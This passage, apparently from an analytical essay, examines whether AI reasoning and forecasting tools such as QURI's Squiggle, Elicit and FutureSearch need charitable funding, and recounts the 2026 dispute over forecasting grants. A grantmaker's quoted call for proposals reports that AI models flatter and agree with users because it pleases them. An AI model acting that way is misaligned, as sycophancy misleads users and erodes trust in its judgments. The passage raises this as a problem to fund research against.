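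The most developed version of the argument came from Manifund, a nonprofit platform for charitable funding, about a month after QURI wound down. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol N and Austin (2026) argued that a company is just another legal structure for doing good. However, it can earn revenue only from excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from people who do not pay, and only from users who can afford them. Where those conditions hold, they favoured companies because revenue gives feedback within days, while a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds and then hears from a grantmaker rather than a user.

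QURI's work has mixed results on this test. Squiggle Hub was excludable, since QURI could have charged for accounts. But the Squiggle language was open source, so anyone could run it for free, and once a researcher publishes an estimate, anyone can read it. Carol N and Austin themselves listed research for publication and projects with no room to grow among those that should perhaps stay nonprofit, and much of QURI's work fits one of these categories.

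Their arithmetic is also less favourable to small projects than they suggest. They calculate that tax-deductible donations make a nonprofit about 59% richer, assuming a tax rate of 37%, but say that a 10% better chance of growing tenfold is worth "way more". That extra chance adds 90% to a company's expected size, so the company comes out ahead. But if the extra chance is below about 6.5%, the deduction is worth more, and someone who agrees with Gooen about the market for numeric tools could easily put it lower.

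Ben Stewart, who works at the grantmaker Longview, objected in the comments that a founder can't be obsessed with both profit and doing good. He argued that the best outcomes on either measure are far better than typical ones and take single-minded effort, and that the choices that lead to huge profits are seldom the ones that do the most good. In his view, a company that does a lot of good but makes mediocre profits might as well have been a nonprofit. He also expected much more charitable money to arrive soon, which would make nonprofits easier to fund.

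Austin Chen, who co-wrote the post, agreed that the biggest companies are not the most beneficial. But he argued that shares reward people who build something successful, and that those people can then fund and advise the next founders. He also argued that charitable funding was still painfully slow. He wrote that possible donors to his own projects had spent weeks or months each asking why somebody else wasn't paying. He proposed that new organisations should normally be companies, and that large charitable funders should act as the final buyers by paying prizes for good work after it is done.

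Under that proposal, the money still comes from donors. A company that depends on charitable prizes has investors and shares, but it has not found customers who will pay for its product out of self-interest. Chen's arrangement may well be better than ordinary grants, but it does not show whether the market will supply a tool without charity.

The same is partly true of Surplus, an incubator for software startups that Manifund helps to run. Austin (2026) announced it in *Surplus* on 12 June, a week before QURI's announcement. It offers founders three months of support and $100,000 for roughly a 5% stake. AI for epistemics is the first of its three categories, and the examples include Elicit, several forecasting companies and Gooen's LongtermWiki. Part of the pitch is that charities will soon receive vast sums from people who got rich at AI companies, and will need to buy services. A commenter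 pointed out that about half of the examples were nonprofits or close to it.

Gooen recommended Surplus to readers in June 2026 and called it "for-profit only". However, its announcement allows a grant to a committed nonprofit, though Surplus promises to try to argue the founders out of it. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* reported about a month after the launch that Chen had raised $1.5 million for the first group and interviewed 20 founders. The group was due to present its work to investors and donors in October. It is much too early to know whether any of its companies can support themselves.

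### Commercial firms in 2026

Elicit, which makes software for finding and analysing scientific papers, is the best example of a reasoning tool that began as a nonprofit and became a business. Elicit says that in September 2023 it raised $9 million and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. It raised another $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia. According to Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, by April 2026 the company had held more than 500 conversations with outside advisers and most of the top drug companies.

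Elicit has found customers in the drug industry. It says Oxford PharmaGenesis, a consultancy that advises eight of the ten largest drug companies, used its software to investigate 40 research questions across 500 papers in under a week. It also says Formation Bio, a drug developer, extracted more than 40 statistical variables from 300 papers five times faster than usual. These are the seller's own success stories, and they show that businesses use Elicit for real work, but not whether it makes a profit.

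Elicit moved towards a rich industry, as Gooen would have predicted. But the move seems to have done little harm to charitable researchers, because reading medical papers for a drug company is much like reading them for a health charity. In May 2026 Elicit reported 95% search recall and 96% extraction across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a nonprofit that publishes reviews of medical evidence. A charity that evaluates health programmes gains as much from that as a drug company does. Whether a pivot hurts a company's original users depends largely on how similar their work is to the new customers' work. The real-estate app is useless to charities because its customers do such different work.

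The forecasting companies are younger, and most of what is known about them concerns funding, which reflects investors' hopes rather than sales. FutureSearch is the closest to QURI's community. Six of the ten people on a FutureSearch team page had worked at Metaculus, including FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz. According to Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Schwarz, the company started in August 2023 and raised $5.79 million in seed funding in late 2024. FutureSearch runs a public forecasting platform and sells research services to leading AI companies, according to Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?*, an automated company directory.

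FutureSearch also trades on its own forecasts. Its listing on the job board Simplify gives 3,500 registered users in August 2026, 2,400 of whom had joined within thirty days. The listing also includes the company's claim of 91% annualised returns after fees on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Few people trade in many of these markets, so in a simulation in February, FutureSearch could place only $50,000 of $100,000. Even at 91%, $50,000 earns about $45,000 a year, which would not pay one programmer in San Francisco. For now, the profits are too small to support a company.

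Other firms hope to sell forecasts directly. Mantic, a London startup cofounded by a former Google DeepMind researcher, raised $4 million in August 2025, as Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported. Its backers included the venture arm of DRW, a trading firm, which fits the idea that traders are natural customers. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported in April that Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Sooth Labs plans to forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses.

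Sooth Labs is the strongest evidence against Gooen's view that demand for general judgment is weak. But investors don't seem to be paying for proven accuracy. Cassi, whose system was the best on ForecastBench in July 2026, had raised only £500,000 in December 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it. Sooth was raising more than seventy times as much, with support from famous AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean. The investors may have had good reasons, since you can't tell from a benchmark ranking who can build a large business, but the gap is roughly what you would expect if reputation sells better than accuracy.

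All of these companies also have to compete with general AI models. Gooen warned in 2024 that if the models improved much faster than the software around them, the only useful work might be at the large AI laboratories. Finance is an early test because customers there pay well for specialised research. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports in its headline that revenue is rising at two AI companies that serve financial firms, while competition from Anthropic's model looms. Elicit now works with the general models as well as competing with them. Since July 2026, its customers' own AI agents have been able to use its software, so it may still be able to charge people who do most of their research in a chatbot.

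## Which tools need donors, and have donors paid for them?

Gooen never published a full ranking of what donors should fund. His June 2024 notes left the priorities for philanthropic work, and estimates of its cost-effectiveness, to later research. Over the next year or so he described many possible tools, and companies seem to have little reason to build five of them well. He explicitly named only one of the five as something donors could pay for. The case for donors funding the other four is an inference from what he wrote about the tools and the market.

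| Tool | What Gooen wrote | Should donors pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline forecasters | Useful as a standard for testing other systems (2024) | Inferred |
| Public evaluations of AI reasoning | Would make forecasting systems easier to compare (2025) | Inferred |
| AI estimates of what charity projects are worth | A possible research project with a cash prize (2025) | Inferred |
| AI auditors of powerful organisations | Could check legal compliance and flag dangerous procedures (2025) | Inferred |
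| AI advice on strategy | If it is cheap enough, donors could pay for most of the critical work (2025) | Stated for government, inferred for AI safety |

A baseline forecaster is a simple AI system that stays the same so that researchers can measure others against it. This helps when two systems were tested on different questions, because one set may be easier. Forecasts are often graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose one new system scores 0.15 on its questions and another scores 0.20 on a different set. If the baseline scores 0.16 on the first set and 0.26 on the second, the first system improved on it by 0.01 and the second by 0.06.

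Gooen suggested a small web service that would offer several fixed versions of a forecaster and that researchers could trust to stay online. Few customers would pay for an old forecaster when a better one is available, so this service is probably the clearest case for a donor. Somebody would have to keep adding new versions, because a model's background knowledge goes out of date.

In 2025, Gooen proposed evaluations that test whether an AI's forecasts agree with each other. If a system gives a law a 30% chance of passing by June and a 25% chance of passing by December, at least one figure is wrong, and evaluators can tell without waiting for the outcome. His list of nine project ideas included these evaluations and AI agents that audit organisations developing AI. An auditing agent could read private records and report problems without publishing the records. In another comment from around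 that time, he called such auditors "perhaps crucial to get right" but difficult to do well. An AI company might pay for its own auditor, but outsiders would then have reason to doubt the results.

For charity projects, Gooen imagined a public list of 20 to 100 blog posts, research articles and other work. People would compete to rank the items by value and could defend their rankings in writing. A language model would read all the entries and produce its own ranking, and the entry closest to the model's ranking would win. Gooen expected the model's judgments to be mediocre at first. The contest would also reward people for persuading the model, whether or not their rankings were right.

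The only tool Gooen explicitly linked to donors was AI advice for governments. He pictured a donor-funded think tank that would use AI to work out the best plans for much of the government. This would avoid the slow process of getting agencies to adopt AI themselves, but officials could still ignore the plans.

### Why an accurate tool might lose

Gooen has argued that few people reward accuracy, and in a 2025 comment he imagined where that could lead. In his story, by 2028 most people use an AI reasoning system that suits their politics, and managers use confident ones sold by consultancies. Evaluations show which system is the most accurate, but hardly anyone cares, and that system is popular only with some technical academics and hedge funds. It is off-putting to talk to, its outputs include controversial views, and it gets little promotion.

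Betting does not settle the matter. People give their own system money to bet with, and at first the accurate one wins. But after a while all the systems agree on precise near-term facts, and the less accurate ones develop worldviews that are very hard to test or in which the bets are unimportant. They then compete for the people who haven't chosen a side. Eventually most people, especially those with significant resources, are committed to one system and leave more and more decisions to it. Gooen called this "epistemic lock-in".

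This is a story rather than a forecast, and Gooen gave no probability for it. But the mechanism is plausible, because companies can lose customers over mistakes only where somebody can check them. That is a reason not to leave reasoning tools entirely to companies, though Gooen did not draw that conclusion in the comment. It is less clear what a donor should do. In his story, the accurate system and the evaluations that favour it already exist, so a donor would have to get people to use a good system before they commit to a bad one, which is closer to marketing than to research.

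Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, made a more modest case for donations in its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. It predicted that AI companies would largely stop their research tools from inventing academic papers and court cases, because such errors hurt the product. Subtler errors and biases might remain if they did not hurt sales. Its best example was sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them. Mild flattery often makes users more satisfied, so companies have an incentive to leave it in. This seems a better basis for grants than the 2028 story, because the incentive already exists.

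### Would AI companies build the tools anyway?

Gooen's main doubt in 2024 was that nonprofit projects would achieve nothing, which he considered the most likely way for work in the area to fail. He thought companies would probably take the obvious opportunities, and AI laboratories might build the useful functions into their models. One of his examples was editing long documents. At the time, a language model asked to make a few changes would slowly rewrite the whole document. A developer could write software that asks the model only for the changes and then applies them, but that software would no longer be needed if the AI company fixed the problem in the model itself.

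Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in 2024. To choose projects that would last, Finnveden suggested favouring problems that more computing power will not solve by default and that industry has little reason to put huge efforts into. The first condition comes from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that use more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human know-how.

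Much of Squiggle AI's scaffolding fails this test. Its error checks suited the models of 2024, but newer models make fewer or different mistakes. Finnveden preferred software that writes and resolves huge numbers of forecasting questions, since more computing power makes it more useful. He also wanted people to work out how to train models only on old text and then test them on what happened next. This is hard because an old news article may include updates made after the event. Some researchers had dealt with this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut their system off from most of the web.

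Finnveden still saw some value in work that soon goes out of date. A good demonstration could persuade AI companies and governments to invest, though he was only somewhat convinced it would. Gooen similarly thought that Anthropic, and perhaps Google DeepMind, would respond well to good work on AI and epistemics, for instance by adopting an internal auditor. A donor could then pay for the prototype and a company for the rest. The donation would matter only if the company would not soon have had the same idea anyway.

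Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) is more discouraging for small developers. It argues that model quality was the main limit on reasoning tools two years earlier, but that many useful tools would now work with existing models and nobody has built them. As AI takes over more of the development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools, and making the tools truthful where the truth is hard to check.

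A nonprofit of QURI's size can't outspend an AI laboratory, but Gooen wrote in 2025 that AI could make software vastly cheaper to develop. He estimated that even a very simple web application with over 100,000 users could easily cost $1 million to $10 million a year. Cheaper programming would help a small group run something like Squiggle Hub, but improving a forecasting system may still take thousands of expensive experiments.

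Forethought suggests that groups with less money but better incentives focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which can cost less than building them. It thinks investors are probably already willing to fund forecasting, and that data might be the most useful investment there. One of its examples is models trained with strict historical cutoffs, which Finnveden had also wanted. Of the candidates in Gooen's writing, public evaluations and baseline forecasters therefore have the strongest case for donor funding. The case for advice on AI safety strategy is harder to judge, because the market may not reward good advice, but better general models will improve it whether or not donors pay.

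### The 2026 dispute over forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy's expansion of its forecasting grants in early 2024 immediately prompted disagreement about whether the field deserved the money. The forecaster Eli Lifland argued that most of Open Philanthropy's earlier forecasting grants looked much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He was most excited about AI products for forecasting and reasoning, and named FutureSearch and Elicit as models. He also wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money, as a sign that their work was valuable. Gooen recorded a podcast with him about the disagreement, and the published summary described the question of priorities as unresolved. FutureSearch and Elicit have since raised millions from investors, which suggests that the kind of product Lifland favoured may be the least dependent on donors.

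*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* revived the argument in spring 2026. Its author, Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and said it had achieved little. He contrasted this with hens freed from cages and the roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought forecasting lacked a clear problem to solve and survived because effective altruists enjoy it. He cited Squiggle as an example of the spending, writing that donors had funded "even entire programming languages". He argued that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions rather than to platforms and software.

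Some of Marcus's figures were unreliable. He had written that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions for research and teaching. Someone from the centre replied that this was false and that most of its income came from clients, and Marcus accepted the correction. But the same person agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, namely platforms and research.

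Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest defence. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish many of the details. His clearest public example was a tournament on existential risks. The forecasters expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, which partly inspired Open Philanthropy to fund better ones. He thought critics should compare the institute with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

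The benchmark example shows that a grantmaker responded to research by an organisation it funds, not that a government made a better decision. The confidential work may be more important, but outsiders can't check it. It is also unclear whether the advice was good. One critic pointed out that superforecasters in the same tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which he thought far too low, and suggested that the institute might have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg himself said that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

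An economist who works on a platform for predicting research results said she uses forecasts of an experiment's effect to help decide how many participants it needs. In her team's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and even five forecasters gave much of the benefit. Forecasts improve this specific decision, but it is very different from the government policies that donors hoped to influence.

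The founder of Cultivate Labs, which sells forecasting software, offered a different diagnosis. He has worked in the field since 2006, and his two companies have served more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He said clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the software was poor or the forecasts were inaccurate. Using an accurate forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He has an obvious reason to say that his product was not at fault, but saying that customers did not use it is unlikely to help him sell it.

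If he is right, AI solves only one of the two problems. Language models can make the forecasts without employees taking part, but managers can ignore an AI's forecast as easily as a human one. He wanted donors to fund research on how organisations use forecasts, for example on arrangements in which leaders agree beforehand how a forecast will change a decision. Someone at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also doubted the value of greater precision, since he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. He thought much of the benefit came from the process of forecasting, because people have to ask clear questions and find out where they disagree.

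Most of the dispute was about platforms and human forecasters, so it settles little about QURI's estimation tools. Still, QURI has the same trouble showing results. If Squiggle AI saves a researcher two hours on each model, and her time is worth $50 an hour, it would have to replace about 2,600 handmade models a year to repay QURI's 2025 budget of about $262,000. It almost certainly did not replace that many. But if the tools helped a funder who gives away $10 million a year do 2.6% more good, that would cover the budget. Nobody could detect an improvement that small, so a donor has to decide whether it is plausible.

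### Who paid for QURI?

Gooen's early funding came from effective altruist funders. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $70,000 in 2019, and he later became one of its guest managers, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021). By June 2022, QURI had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. When FTX collapsed that November, QURI lost a funder that was also Squiggle's most ambitious user. Gooen has since also thanked Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and several independent donors.

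Coefficient Giving looked like a natural replacement for the Future Fund. One commenter in the 2026 dispute said its forecasting fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving planned to give another $8 million to $10 million through its call for AI proposals, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In the call, it named Squiggle AI as existing work in one of the areas it wanted to support, and thanked Gooen for discussions and suggestions. It preferred nonprofits and held companies to a higher standard.

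Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced it was winding down the forecasting fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. It gave no reason in either notice. Forecasting projects now have to compete directly with other work on AI, roughly as Lifland's criticism implied they should.

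In June 2026, a commenter hoped to raise about $1 million over two years to take over QURI. Gooen warned that raising money had been "definitely not trivial". QURI had mostly asked for much less, one year at a time. He said the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving had both taken an interest in the area and then stopped fairly quickly, while most other effective altruist funders concentrated on technical AI safety or biological risks. He thought new donations from people at Anthropic might change this but had not seen it happen yet. He also warned that an incubator could easily create organisations that nobody would fund.

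EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, expects AI fortunes to bring far more money into the field and says the shortage is of organisations able to use it. In 2026 it closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, and launched the Transformative AI Fund. Its view is largely a prediction about AI safety as a whole, while Gooen was describing past fundraising in one small area. QURI found money hard to raise even though it was an established organisation with working software. Funders may have thought its work less valuable than the alternatives.

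The new fund could pay for tools like QURI's, since it lists forecasting among the areas that support its main work. But it began with only about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Even $150,000 would have covered less than seven months of QURI's 2025 budget. The fund also prefers new projects to established organisations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not list QURI among its 2025 or 2026 grants, though QURI may not have applied. Its 2025 grants include $750,000 for Metaculus. Its 2026 grants include $298,000 for Sage Future, which has developed forecasting tools, and $238,000 for Goodheart Labs to work on AI-written community notes, which add context to misleading social media posts. The Goodheart Labs grant is nearly as large as QURI's entire 2025 budget, so at least one major funder is still willing to pay for a small AI reasoning project.
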